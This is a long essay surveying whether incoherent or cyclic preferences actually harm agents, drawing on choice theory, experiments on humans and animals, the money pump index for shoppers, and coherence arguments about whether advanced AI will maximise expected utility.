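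This explains why ending up with A− is a loss even for an agent that claims to like it, but not how to compare 225 with 1000. The man wants less pain and more money, and those two attitudes alone don't determine how much pain $7.75 million is worth. Measuring his harm therefore still requires some overall judgement, even if that judgement could be wrong.

### Whether the next step is really an improvement

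Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, sets out a reply from standard choice theory. At some point the next $10,000 must be worth less to the man than avoiding the pain that comes with it. If he is rational, he won't prefer to take that step, so his preferences won't form a circle. Economists use the same reasoning to find the best level of pollution, which is the point where one more unit would start to do more harm than good.

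The arithmetic supports this reply. If every setting has a value, and setting 1000 has a lower value than setting 0, then the 1,000 steps between them add up to a loss, so at least one step must be a loss by itself. In the model, the man loses about 0.001 units in the step to 226 and about half a unit in the step to 1000.

*The Self-Torturer*, a chapter of the book *Paradox Lost*, argues that a step can hurt the self-torturer even if he can't feel it, because a person can be in slightly more pain without being able to detect the increase. It adds that this undetectable harm can outweigh a benefit he can detect. Andreou's principle also depends on pain increasing undetectably. If neighbouring settings were equally painful, they would differ only in money, and stopping anywhere below 1000 would violate the principle.

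Budolfson also describes a case that makes the reply less convincing. Suppose a technician starts the man at 225 and offers him $10,000 to go up a single step, with no further offers. Even if he knows that 225 is best for him, it may seem reasonable to accept, because the extra pain is so slight. Preferring 226 could then be rational even though it is slightly worse for him. One such step does him almost no harm, but the steps from 225 to 1000 together leave him about 276 units worse off.

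The best setting may also be no use to him if he can't find it. He can try out the pain, but he can't try out living with it for years, or living with millions of dollars while in pain. Budolfson advises going up until one can tell that one has passed the best setting, and then stopping. If the man in the model notices this 50 settings past it, he stops at 275 and loses only about 2.5 units. Since the prudential test compares him with an available alternative, it may be fairer to compare him with someone who stops at 275 than at exactly 225.

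### Five measures compared

Suppose the self-torturer goes all the way to 1000. The table compares five ways of deciding whether he is worse off. For the last, suppose a charity has asked him to raise $2 million.

| Measure | Best place to stop | Verdict on stopping at 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 1000 | The best possible outcome |
| The judgement of every one of his selves | None | Worse than 0, but every setting is worse than some other |
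| The judgement of his self at the start | Wherever he first plans to stop | Worse than his plan, unless he planned to go to 1000 |
| Welfare, whatever he prefers | 225 | 276 units worse than the best |
| Success at an assigned goal | Anywhere from 200 up | A success |

Money is easy to count, and it measures this well if the agent always wants more of it and nothing else has changed. It therefore suits the opening story, where the agent ends up with the A it started with. It fails badly for the self-torturer because he gets the money by giving up something else he cares about.

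If we consult the preferences of all of an agent's selves, we don't have to choose between them. In the three-day market, all three selves of the present-biased agent preferred what it had originally owned, so it was clearly worse off after trading. But an agent's selves often disagree, as they do about taking the 100 on day 30, and then we can't use this measure to judge whether the agent is worse off.

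The self-torturer's preferences don't change, so his selves in different weeks agree about every pair of settings, but the preferences they share are cyclic. They all prefer 0 to 1000, but they also all prefer 226 to 225. Requiring unanimity therefore doesn't help with an agent whose preferences are cyclic and stable.

We can settle disagreements between an agent's selves by giving one of them the final say. Lattimore and Hutter did this when they measured regret by the agent's weights at the first step. The first self is a natural choice for judging whether an agent carried out its plans. But the self-torturer at setting 0 hasn't lived with the pain or the wealth, and it isn't obvious why he should decide rather than his self at 1000, who has lived with both. Whichever self decides also has cyclic preferences, so it needs a rule for choosing among all the settings.

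A measure of welfare gives a clear answer and explains how the man can be wrong to prefer 226 to 225. But somebody has to supply the numbers. If money mattered a third more to him, so that the value of setting s was 40√s − s, the best setting would be 400, and 1000 would be better than 0. We couldn't tell from his choices which formula was right, since he would go up every week in both cases.

Economists face the same problem in preference purification, the attempt to work out what people would prefer if they made no mistakes. Thoma points out that this means treating some of a person's actual choices as mistakes by that person's own standards. Those standards therefore can't be the person's actual preferences.

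Judging an agent by an assigned goal avoids the problem of cycles. A reward function, for example, gives each outcome a number, and as *A confusion about preference orderings* notes, numbers can't be ordered in a cycle. One can therefore score an agent however confused its preferences are. Biologists can score animals in much the same way by counting surviving offspring. But success at a goal shows how well the agent serves whoever set it, which may have little to do with the agent's own good. The self-torturer is in agony even though he has raised five times what the charity wanted.

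The right measure depends on why someone wants to know. A charity that wants to know whether its fundraiser is effective can use the last measure, but his doctor can't. The case against an agent is strongest when it is worse off on several measures. The agent that pays 3 units and ends up with A has less money than if it had refused to trade, and all its selves would rather have A and the 3 units. It also has lower welfare if the money would have done it any good. The measures give different results for the self-torturer because he got something in return for his pain.

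### What counts as part of an outcome

All five measures compare outcomes, so their results depend on how we describe those outcomes. In *A confusion about preference orderings*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist imagines an agent that can go from A to B to C and back to A for free. If A, B and C include everything the agent cares about, going round the circle even 10,000 times can't make it worse off, because it ends up where it started.

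A cycle causes a loss only when the outcomes include something that the agent can't get back. An agent that starts with A and $10 and ends with A and $7 hasn't returned to its starting point, and could do so only if it got $3 for nothing. So whether a cycle does harm depends partly on the world outside the agent.

The agent may also care about the trades themselves. One commenter on the post mentions somebody who wants to travel endlessly from Chicago to New York to San Francisco and back. That person returns to Chicago with less money, but has spent it on a trip they wanted. Likewise, an agent that enjoys going round a cycle of trades may be no worse off for paying to do so.

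But if we may always assume that the agent enjoyed itself, no money pump can do harm. In the forum discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, one participant argues that a pumped agent must gain something from each trade, since otherwise it wouldn't agree to it. Another replies that the agent trades each gain away and ends up with strictly less than it had, including anything intangible. A further reply is that if fleeting gains count as real, the human preferences that people call intransitive may not be intransitive.

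An example in the comments on nostalgebraist's post helps separate the two kinds of case. Somebody likes to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and pays $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and Monday. They spend $2 a week and keep returning to the same shirts, but nobody is exploiting them, because "green on Saturday" and "green on Monday" are different outcomes to them and they get the shirt they want each time.

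Now suppose the same person has a ticket for a red shirt next Monday. For that day they prefer yellow to red, green to yellow and red to green. They swap the red ticket for a yellow one, swap that for a green one, and then pay $1 to swap the green one for the original red one. If they care only about which colour they wear on which day and how much money they have, they have lost $1 for nothing. Including the date in the description of each option doesn't change this, because all three tickets are for the same Monday.

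Nostalgebraist objects to the theory behind this example, which treats an outcome as a complete history of the world. If agents may have any preferences at all about complete histories, those preferences could change completely from one moment to the next without breaking any rule, so the theory would rule out almost nothing. Nostalgebraist adds that nobody making a real decision has an immediate preference between two complete histories.

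The commenter who proposed the shirts replies that one can group histories when the agent doesn't care about the differences between them. For the person with the tickets, all histories in which they wear red next Monday and have the same amount of money can count as one outcome, however many times they swapped tickets. The argument then applies only to agents that are indifferent to such differences, but the commenter thinks most realistic agents are.

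This suggests a way to check a redescription. If the extra feature really matters to the agent, it should affect other choices too, and not just the one that needs excusing. One can offer the whole series as a single purchase:

- The person who changes shirts twice a week would gladly pay $2 for a green weekend followed by red weekdays.
- The person with the tickets would refuse to pay $1 for three swaps that end with the ticket they already have.
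- Somebody who enjoys swapping tickets would pay the $1, knowing exactly how it will end.

The second person is worse off after the trades, but the third isn't. The third could still lose money another way. If they preferred a round of swaps in June to one in July, one in July to one in August, and one in August to one in June, a trader could build a money pump from those rounds.

The same check works for feelings about what might have been. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares two gambles that each leave a person with £0. In the first, they turned down a certain £1,000 for a 99% chance of at least that much. In the second, they had an 81% chance of winning nothing anyway. The textbook points out that the first loss may leave them much more frustrated. If they would also pay not to find out how close they had come to winning, that is good evidence that the frustration belongs in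 the description of the outcome.

Gustafsson's rule for describing outcomes depends on whether rationality *allows* an agent to care about a difference, but to measure harm we need to know whether the agent does care. A person may have no good reason to enjoy swapping tickets, but if they do enjoy it, they got that enjoyment for the dollar they paid.

### Whether an incoherent agent has a reason to change

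Even if everyone else agrees that an agent's preferences cost it money, the agent may not see this as a reason to change them. The researcher Katja Grace asks why it should. The agent lost money because it preferred every trade it made. From its point of view, the improvements it paid for are worth as much as the money it lost, so it could as easily count them in favour of its preferences as count the loss against them.

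One inconsistency in an agent's values can quickly lead to many others. Suppose an agent always values an apple at both $1 and $2. It will trade one apple for $2, then trade the $2 for two apples at $1 each. By repeating this it can get to four apples, then eight, and it can reverse the trades to get back to one. It is indifferent to every trade, so it implicitly counts one apple and eight apples as equally good. Grace compares this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. An agent that can value anything at any amount could conclude either that it would be better to become more coherent or that it would be better to become less so.

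Slightly incoherent people don't seem to value everything equally, and Grace's impression is that they become more coherent over time. Thoma's account of partial attitudes offers one explanation. Somebody who wants more apples, other things being equal, has a reason of their own to avoid ending up with one when they could have had eight. They can trust this simple attitude more than a comparison they reached through a long chain of trades. An agent without any such attitude would have no reason to prefer one reform of its preferences to another.

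But a reason to avoid the loss isn't automatically a reason for the agent to remove the cycle. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, points out that the agent could instead refuse a trade at the crucial moment, or change its preferences briefly and then change them back. The best argument for removing the cycle permanently applies to agents that want to stay disposed to choose in the same way over time and in different situations. Mr. S. could keep all three of his preferences and refuse to pay for a post he has already held. On Thoma's view, he has a reason to give up one of those preferences if it bothers him that the post he ends up with depends on the order in which the department head makes the offers.

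## Checking whether incoherent choices cost people and animals anything

Once we have chosen a measure of harm, we still need experiments and records of what people do to find out whether incoherent agents do worse by it. Surprisingly few researchers have studied this.

### A search for people who lost money

Arkes and colleagues searched a database of journal articles for "money pump" and "Dutch book" along with words for transitivity and intransitivity. They found 107 articles and read in full any that seemed to test whether people with intransitive preferences get exploited. None described a person being continually exploited through a cycle of three or more options.

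They then searched for articles on preference reversals, in which a person ranks two options one way when choosing between them and the other way when pricing them. Of the 1,036 articles they found, only four tested whether reversals left people worse off. Another 200 publications dealt with people whose choice between two options changes when a third is added, and none showed that this left them worse off. The reviewers also asked roughly 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Those who replied named ten studies, but only one seemed worth a closer look, and it used hypothetical bets.

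Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence of harm does not show that incoherence is harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or may have found none and struggled to publish the result. The searches found four tests in 1,036 articles, which mainly shows how rarely researchers study the question.

### Making money from a preference reversal

The review gives an example of how a reversal could cost someone money. Lottery ticket A has a high chance of a small prize, and ticket B has a low chance of a large one. A woman chooses A over B, but says she would sell A for no less than $3 and B for no less than $5. She has $2, and a trader lets her go into debt.

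| Trade | Ticket she holds | Her money |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | $2 |
| She buys B for $5 | B | −$3 |
| She swaps B for A | A | −$3 |
| She sells A for $3 | None | $0 |

She has lost $2 and has no ticket. The example assumes she would pay as much for B as she would ask for it, although people often want more for something they own than they would pay to get it. That assumption isn't needed if she already owns B. She will swap it for A and then sell A for $3, even though she would have refused $3 for B.

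Taken at face value, her answers form a cycle: she prefers A to B, B to $4, and $4 to A. The four experiments that tested for cost were therefore close to real money pumps. In each, the experimenters used trades of this kind to take money from people who had reversed, and Arkes and colleagues report what happened next:

- Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) saw reversals fall from 33% to half that after three rounds, and to below 5% after the ninth.
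- Chu and Chu (1990) counted 55 reversals before trading began and 1 after three trades. In groups limited to two trades, the number fell from 39 to 5.
- Cherry and Shogren (2007) found that after three rounds only 2 of their 54 participants still reversed.
- Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) saw no drop in the number of reversals, which was already low, but the average cost of each one fell by 39%.

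Arkes and colleagues conclude that people quickly learn to avoid these losses, which is reassuring for anyone who cares only about harm. But the participants corrected their preferences because someone exploited them and took their money, so a person whom nobody exploits may never learn to do the same. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010) ran six rounds of similar lottery choices for real money, without trades that exploited reversals, and the reversals did not become less common. They did become less common in some repeated auctions, so exploitation isn't the only way people can learn.

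The quick learning is also some evidence that people regard being pumped as a loss rather than a fair price for trades they enjoyed. However, this learning depends on small, repeated losses, so it would not protect someone from a trader who took a million dollars with the first offer.

### How often preferences really form a circle

Another possible reason nobody has found a human money pump is that few people have cyclic preferences. Someone who answers carelessly will sometimes produce a cycle by accident, but a trader can't reliably exploit accidental cycles.

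Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, separated intransitive preferences from mistakes by asking the same questions repeatedly. In one series, 127 students compared a 50% chance of $100, a 90% chance of $50, and $37 for certain, making each comparison four times. Nine students gave cyclic answers in the first set of comparisons, but only two repeated the same cycle when the experimenters swapped the positions of the options. Of the 45 students who gave the same answers all four times, 44 were transitive. The data were consistent with everybody having transitive preferences and making some mistakes.

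Other lotteries may produce real cycles. Suppose each of three lotteries gives one of its prizes with equal probability:

- A pays 2, 4 or 9.
- B pays 1, 6 or 8.
- C pays 3, 5 or 7.

A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B pays more than C in five, and C pays more than A in five. Anyone who always takes the lottery more likely to pay the higher prize will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, even though all three pay 5 on average. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* reports that Butler and Pogrebna ran experiments on this type of problem and concluded that the cycles they saw reflected real preferences, not noise.

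Cycles also occur in much simpler animals. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* describes a worm that, at certain doses, prefers the smell of trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers ruled out the possibility that each worm ranked the smells consistently and the cycle appeared only in the group's choices. Such a cycle harms a worm only if following it deprives the worm of something, such as food.

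### Inconsistent people who came out ahead

The best-known evidence that incoherence might be profitable comes from Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010), in *Inconsistency Pays?* They gave 881 people in Canada 40 choices between sooner and later payments and 32 choices between gambles. In one set of five questions, people could have $65 today or wait a year for 5%, 20%, 50%, 100% or 200% more. Other sets delayed both dates by a day, a month or a year, or shortened the wait to a month. They classed 758 of the 881 people as time-inconsistent because they answered differently in two sets with the same wait.

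The time-inconsistent people came out $213 ahead on average, and the highest and lowest totals were $1,159 apart. The gap hardly changed when Berg and colleagues adjusted for risk-taking, income and other differences between people. The choices were real, but the $213 is a difference between calculated totals, not money that anyone took home. The researchers added up the value of everything a person chose, discounting later payments by 5% a year.

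This way of counting favours patience, because waiting was worth at least as much as the $65 in every question with a one-year wait. Three imaginary people show the effect on the four sets with that wait:

| How the person answers | Time-consistent? | Total compared with always taking the $65 |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the $65 | Yes | Same |
| Waits only if the $65 is a year away | No | About $206 more |
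| Always waits | Yes | About $855 more |

The inconsistent person does better than the impatient one but much worse than the patient one. Berg and colleagues say that most of their consistent subjects were consistently impatient or consistently averse to risk, so their result doesn't show that inconsistency earns money. But it shows that making people consistent can be a bad way to help them, since the second person in the table would become consistent by never waiting.

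The experiment also provides little evidence about present bias. As the payments moved further away, 211 people changed their answers only toward more patience, 144 only toward less, and 403 in both directions. Questions about money may also be a poor way to detect the bias. *Working over Time* reports an experiment in which people showed very little time inconsistency over money but considerably more when deciding how to spread out unpleasant work. Those with more present bias over work were also more likely to want a binding commitment.

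In *Inconsistent Retirement Timing*, Merkle, Schreiber and Weber surveyed more than 2,000 people online and found that time-inconsistent people retired 1.75 years earlier on average. Among people still working, the planned retirement age fell as they got older, and it fell about twice as fast for those who were time-inconsistent. This looks like the reversal that theory predicts, in which the temptation to stop work grows as retirement approaches. Whether retiring earlier is a loss depends on the measure, because it leaves people with less money but more free time, and they may judge that trade-off differently when they retire than when they made the plan.

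### Firms that profit from present bias

Some businesses exploit naive agents as the lone trader did. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied the records of 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a monthly contract paid over $70 a month and went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 a visit, though a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10. On average, they gave up $600 in savings over their membership.

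A sophisticated member might deliberately pay a flat fee because it makes each extra visit free and so encourages exercise, but that wouldn't explain why members delayed cancelling after they had stopped going. Members who paid extra for a monthly contract, which let them leave at any time, were also 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than those who had signed up for a year. DellaVigna and Malmendier think members were most likely overconfident about their future self-control or efficiency. If so, the $600 is a real, measured loss, but false beliefs at least partly caused it.

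*Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (2010), by Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi, models a similar problem in lending. The lenders offer cheap loans with fast repayment and large penalties for falling behind. Suppose a borrower with the earlier present bias, where β is ½ and δ is 1, must repay 100 next month or 150 the month after. When signing, the borrower values these costs at 50 and 75, and so plans to repay on time. A month later, the immediate payment counts as 100 and the delayed one as only 75, so the borrower delays and pays 50 more than planned.

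Competition protected the naive agent who could trade freely at market prices, but it doesn't protect these borrowers. Lenders in the model compete by offering cheaper advertised terms, then recover the money through penalties. They make no excess profit, while borrowers who misjudge their self-control borrow too much and suffer large losses. Heidhues and Kőszegi show that banning large penalties for putting off small repayments can make borrowers better off. These are predictions from a model, although the loan terms it predicts match those of many credit cards and subprime mortgages.

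Arkes and colleagues' searches would easily miss cases like these, because nobody leads the customer round a cycle and the losses aren't labelled "money pump". Customers also get much less help in learning than people in the lottery experiments did. A gym, for example, doesn't show its members each month what they would have saved with a ten-visit pass.

### Choices that suit their surroundings

Arkes and colleagues would judge a way of choosing by its ecological rationality, meaning how well it achieves the agent's goals in a particular environment. Assessing this involves identifying the goal, the available strategies and the relevant features of the environment, then working out where each strategy does better than the others.

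One of their examples is a family of shortcuts that compare two options on the most important feature and move on to the next only if the first doesn't decide between them. These shortcuts can produce cycles, but in a study of 51 environments, 90% to 97% of comparisons met at least one of three conditions under which such a shortcut gives the same answer as a rule that weighs and adds up all the features. Weighing and adding never produces a cycle, so wherever the two agree on every pair, the shortcut's choices are transitive too. This is good evidence that a rule that can produce cycles can still be safe to use, but not that people can safely act on the cycles it does produce.

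Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) provide a more direct case in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*. In their model of animal feeding, choosing in a circle can give an animal its best chance of surviving and reproducing. In one version, described by Arkes and colleagues, an animal uses 1 unit of energy in each period, can store up to 40, and dies if it runs out. Finding food brings 2 units.

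| Feeding place | Chance of finding food | Chance that a predator kills the animal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | None |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

If the animal has between 15 and 38 units, it does best to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. C beats B because it offers more food at the same risk. The other two choices depend on what the animal can do if it has bad luck later. If we ignore predators and the limit on storage, an animal that is down to 14 units has about a 1 in 5 million chance of ever starving if it stays at C, compared with about 6% if it stays at B. An animal that can switch to C can therefore feed safely at A until its reserves run low, while one that can only switch to B has to start building up its reserves much earlier.

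Arkes and colleagues conclude that an animal that obeyed transitivity here would be worse off. But the animal's goal is coherent, because every choice serves its survival. It chooses A over C only because C will still be there later. To money-pump the animal, a trader would have to take C away, and the animal would then no longer have the option of A with C to fall back on. A defender of transitivity can therefore treat A with that fallback and A without it as different outcomes, as with Broome's traveller. The model shows that choices can look cyclic and do no harm, but it leaves open whether a cycle among fully described outcomes could be equally harmless.

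McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, get a similar result from a model of an animal that gathers food as fast as possible. In this model, the result arises because an option may soon disappear or a better one may soon return. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares the animal to a developer who renovates one house at a time. Suppose house A earns 4 in one month and house B earns 10 in two. If houses like these are always for sale and no others are, B is better because it earns 5 a month. But if house C, which earns 30, will be on the market only next month, the developer should buy A now to be free in time to buy C.

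Experiments on real animals have found losses as well as benefits. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) let starlings choose between options with different chances of a reward. The birds came to prefer the option with the lower chance if it signalled straight away whether the reward was coming. They couldn't use this information, so they got fewer rewards. In the wild, the same preference would bring in more food when a predator learns early that its prey will escape and can look for other prey instead. Houston, McNamara and Steer point out more generally, in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, that rules which do equally well where they evolved can perform differently in a new environment, and some may do very badly there.

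Some apparent inconsistencies in an animal's choices come from changes in its condition rather than from its preferences. Experimenters can't explain the options to an animal, so they have to let it experience them, and *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* points out that this often changes the animal's condition. For example, a bird that has learned about an option that gives a lot of food may be less hungry when it makes its next choice.

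Some evidence also links coherence with success. According to *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, male fruit flies choose mates transitively and have more offspring as a result. But transitivity may not be the cause, because males that simply preferred the most fertile females would also choose transitively and have more offspring.

### Putting a size on incoherence

Most of this evidence sorts agents into coherent and incoherent, although a small inconsistency may matter much less than a large one. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, by Echenique, Lee and Shum, introduced a money pump index to measure the size of an inconsistency in a shopper's purchases. The index assumes that somebody who buys one basket of goods when another was cheaper prefers the one they bought.

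An example in Kader's *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) shows how to calculate it. Basket 1 contains 1, 1 and 2 units of three goods, and basket 2 contains 1, 2 and 1.

| Prices of the three goods | Cost of basket 1 | Cost of basket 2 | What the shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| First occasion: 2, 1 and 4 | 11 | 8 | Basket 1 |
| Second occasion: 2, 3 and 1 | 7 | 9 | Basket 2 |

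Each time, the shopper buys the more expensive basket when the other is available for less, so the purchases form a cycle of two. A trader who bought the opposite basket on each occasion would spend 8 + 7 = 15. If he could sell both baskets to the shopper at the prices the shopper paid, he would collect 11 + 9 = 20 and make a profit of 5. The index is this profit divided by the shopper's spending, which is 5/20, or 25%. If the shopper's purchases contain several cycles, one can average the index across them.

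Echenique and colleagues applied the index to the supermarket purchases of 494 American households over two years, divided into 26 four-week periods. They found at least one cycle in 396 households. The average index for these households was about 6%, or $12.80 out of a typical $213 a month spent on food. The researchers checked only cycles of up to four purchases, because 26 periods allow more than 10²⁵ possible cycles. Kader found a way to estimate the average over cycles of every length by random sampling, and got 6.07% for the same households, compared with 6.10%.

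*Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) uses the amount a trader could extract from a consumer to measure how far that consumer departs from maximising a stable utility function. This does not measure harm, since a household that spent its whole food budget on sugar every month would score zero.

The 396 households didn't lose 6% of their food money to a trader either. Echenique and colleagues call their trader "a fictional character", and a real one would have trouble making the trades. In Kader's example, he can't buy basket 1 for 7 until the second occasion, when the shopper has already bought it for 11. He would need the same prices and choices to recur. Some of the cycles may not be real. The researchers knew the shelf prices but not every coupon discount, and errors of that size could account for all the cycles they found.

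The shopper could still have lost something even with no trader involved. Buying basket 2 on the first occasion and basket 1 on the second would have provided the same food for 15 instead of 20. If the shopper didn't mind the order and could have predicted the second set of prices, the extra 5 units were a real loss by the prudential test. If the shopper could not have known that prices would change, the cheaper plan was not available, and the index measures a saving visible only in hindsight.

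## How training and surroundings affect a learned agent's losses

A learned agent is an artificial agent whose dispositions come from training rather than from rules that a designer wrote. Nobody chooses its preferences one by one or can guarantee that they are coherent. Some researchers still expect the most capable agents to be coherent, because incoherent ones would lose too much. If these researchers are right, the exploitability test also predicts what advanced AI will be like.

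### The argument that advanced AI will maximise expected utility

A bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails has an expected value of £3, the average of the two results weighted by their probabilities. Expected utility is also a weighted average, but it replaces money with the value the agent puts on each outcome, and known chances with the agent's own degrees of belief.

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro sketched an argument in 2008 that advanced AI would maximise expected utility, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. The philosopher Adam Bales sets it out in premises. In outline, Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives this version:

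1. If an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, it acts as if it maximises expected utility.
2. If its preferences break any of the four, somebody could lead it through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss.
3. Advanced AI will not be open to such losses, because they would make it less capable and developers will work hard to make it capable.
4. So advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility.

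The first premise is a mathematical theorem. Its four axioms are:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will swap B for a gamble between A and C when C is unlikely enough, and keep B when C is likely enough.
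- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is identical.

Yudkowsky's own claim is narrower than this argument's conclusion. According to Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, strong and general optimisation should remove the violations that humans can predict, but subtler ones might remain. Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that an AI powerful enough to affect humanity's survival would have gone through such optimisation. One exception would be a system that gets its power from running fixed algorithms on a huge scale and cannot improve itself.

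### Axioms without a money pump

Bales argues that the second premise fails because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent breaks that axiom by refusing to accept any chance of C, however small. It would pay a penny to remove a 10% chance of C, and also to remove a chance of one in a billion. The agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so it doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss, even if the choice may look foolish. An AI that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad might reasonably choose this way. It would not be easy to cheat, either. If somebody promised it an infinite benefit for £100, it would have to consider whether the promise was honest and whether the £100 could do more elsewhere.

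The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to the premise more broadly. Many writers on AI safety have stated that theorems prove it, and an appendix to Thornley's post *there are no coherence theorems* collects examples. One of the writers he quotes describes a choice between acting like a maximiser of expected utility and throwing away resources. But Thornley points out that none of the theorems they cite connects those two things:

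- The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey establish which preferences amount to maximising expected utility. They don't concern losses.
- Dutch book theorems do concern losses, but the losses come from incoherent beliefs.
- The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than another policy in some circumstances and better in none. It applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

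Money-pump arguments connect preferences with losses, but they aren't theorems. They rely on assumptions about how the agent chooses, which a real agent may not satisfy.

Thornley's main example is completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, it would prefer the egg plus $1 to the album. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

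Such an agent could lose money by swapping the egg and $1 for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. But its preferences don't require it to make either trade. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything the agent likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and $1, the agent would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Unlike a resolute agent with cyclic preferences, it doesn't have to refuse something it prefers, because it has no preference between the album and the egg.

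Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works for his purpose, which is to find out how to model an AI's behaviour. Thornley asks instead whether the AI would actually decide by maximising expected utility.

### When the agent doesn't know the coming offers

Thornley's defence assumes that the agent knows the offers in advance. He later came to doubt that assumption as a basis for predicting what AI will do, after a commenter on his post described another agent. This agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. The commenter offers it A or C, and it happens to take C. It then pays a penny to swap C for B and another penny to swap B for A. It ends up with A, which it could have taken at the start, but is 2 cents poorer.

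The money pump works if the agent doesn't know about the later trades. If it did know, it would realise that taking C leads to A minus 2 cents, and it would choose A immediately. Thornley concluded that there may after all be some reason to expect advanced AI to have transitive preferences, though he also saw reasons not to.

In a fair test of rationality, the agent knows which offers it will face. Most agents don't know every future offer in advance, so preferences that are safe in a fair test can still lead to losses in use. Anyone estimating those losses must describe the offers as the agent will actually meet them.

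### Whether avoiding every exploit is worth the cost

The third premise depends on whether protection against every possible exploit would make an AI more capable. Bales doubts that it would, partly because some successful institutions do without such protection. Company boards often vote by majority, which can produce cyclic preferences. On a board of three, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. Companies face strong competition and still use majority votes, so either the cycles do them little harm or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

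Complete protection against money pumps also has limited benefits. An exploiter has to know the AI's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have what the trades require. If an AI has a cycle of preferences involving a rare mineral, anyone who can't get the mineral can't use that cycle to pump it for money. An exploiter who can't use a money pump may be able to use fraud, threats or better information instead.

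Protecting an agent from exploitation has drawbacks. Developers could use the same effort to teach the AI something else, such as how financial markets work. Maximising expected utility exactly also takes too much computation unless the agent describes the world quite coarsely. A third drawback arises if an AI designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and makes its successor transitive by having it prefer A to C. The successor would pay to get A instead of C. The original AI prefers C to A, so it would see the successor as paying for a worse outcome.

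Bales therefore proposes a weaker claim, that developers' work will push AI towards avoiding exploitation, especially in situations it is likely to face and where the danger is serious. But this wouldn't tell us much about what the AI would do unless we also knew something about its goals, because any series of actions maximises expected utility for an agent that values exactly that series. For example, somebody who enjoys swapping tickets gets what they want even if they pay for a series of swaps that leaves them with the ticket they started with.

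### A pressure towards coherence that may be weak

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the idea that incoherent agents are under some pressure to change. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace is the main author, gives four conditions that roughly have to hold before an agent reforms itself:

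- It can detect the incoherence. This may be hard if the problem lies in how many preferences fit together and the agent can't easily inspect them.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The possibility of loss motivates it to become coherent, rather than to conclude that losing money is good.
- It is able to change its own preferences.

An agent's developers could also make the change if they met similar conditions. But they would mainly want its preferences to match their own, and greater coherence might just be a side effect. AI Impacts concludes that the pressure toward coherence exists but may often be too weak to matter.

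Grace expects agents that become more coherent to want more consistent versions of what they already wanted. An agent that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a wish to ride a dolphin. A more coherent agent will probably also get more done. Grace compares an incoherent agent to a company whose three chief executives take turns, one expanding into textiles and the next closing everything outside the main business.

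An agent with cyclic preferences can waste effort even if nobody is trying to exploit it. One participant in an online discussion of money pumps imagines an agent that prefers being near apples to being near bananas, bananas to carrots, and carrots to apples. If it finds all three in one room, it may walk between them forever. Losses like this could create pressure towards coherence in ordinary use.

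### What training leaves untouched

Training changes an agent according to how well its behaviour scores. A loss can therefore correct the agent's preferences only if it occurs in training and lowers the score. Suppose a trading agent tends to prefer C to A, B to C and A to B. During training it can often swap A for C and C for B, but never B for A. It never completes the cycle, so it never pays to get back something it already had. Its tendency to swap B for A can survive training unchanged, and a trader can offer that swap once the agent is in use.

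In lottery experiments, people reversed their preferences much less often after somebody had repeatedly exploited the reversals to take their money. Training can protect an agent in the same way if it includes people or programs that look for cycles in the agent's preferences and exploit them. Training might also protect an agent indirectly, by teaching it to give every option a single score and choose the highest. Its preferences will then be transitive even among options it has never seen. An agent that instead learns different rules for different kinds of comparison can end up with cyclic preferences.

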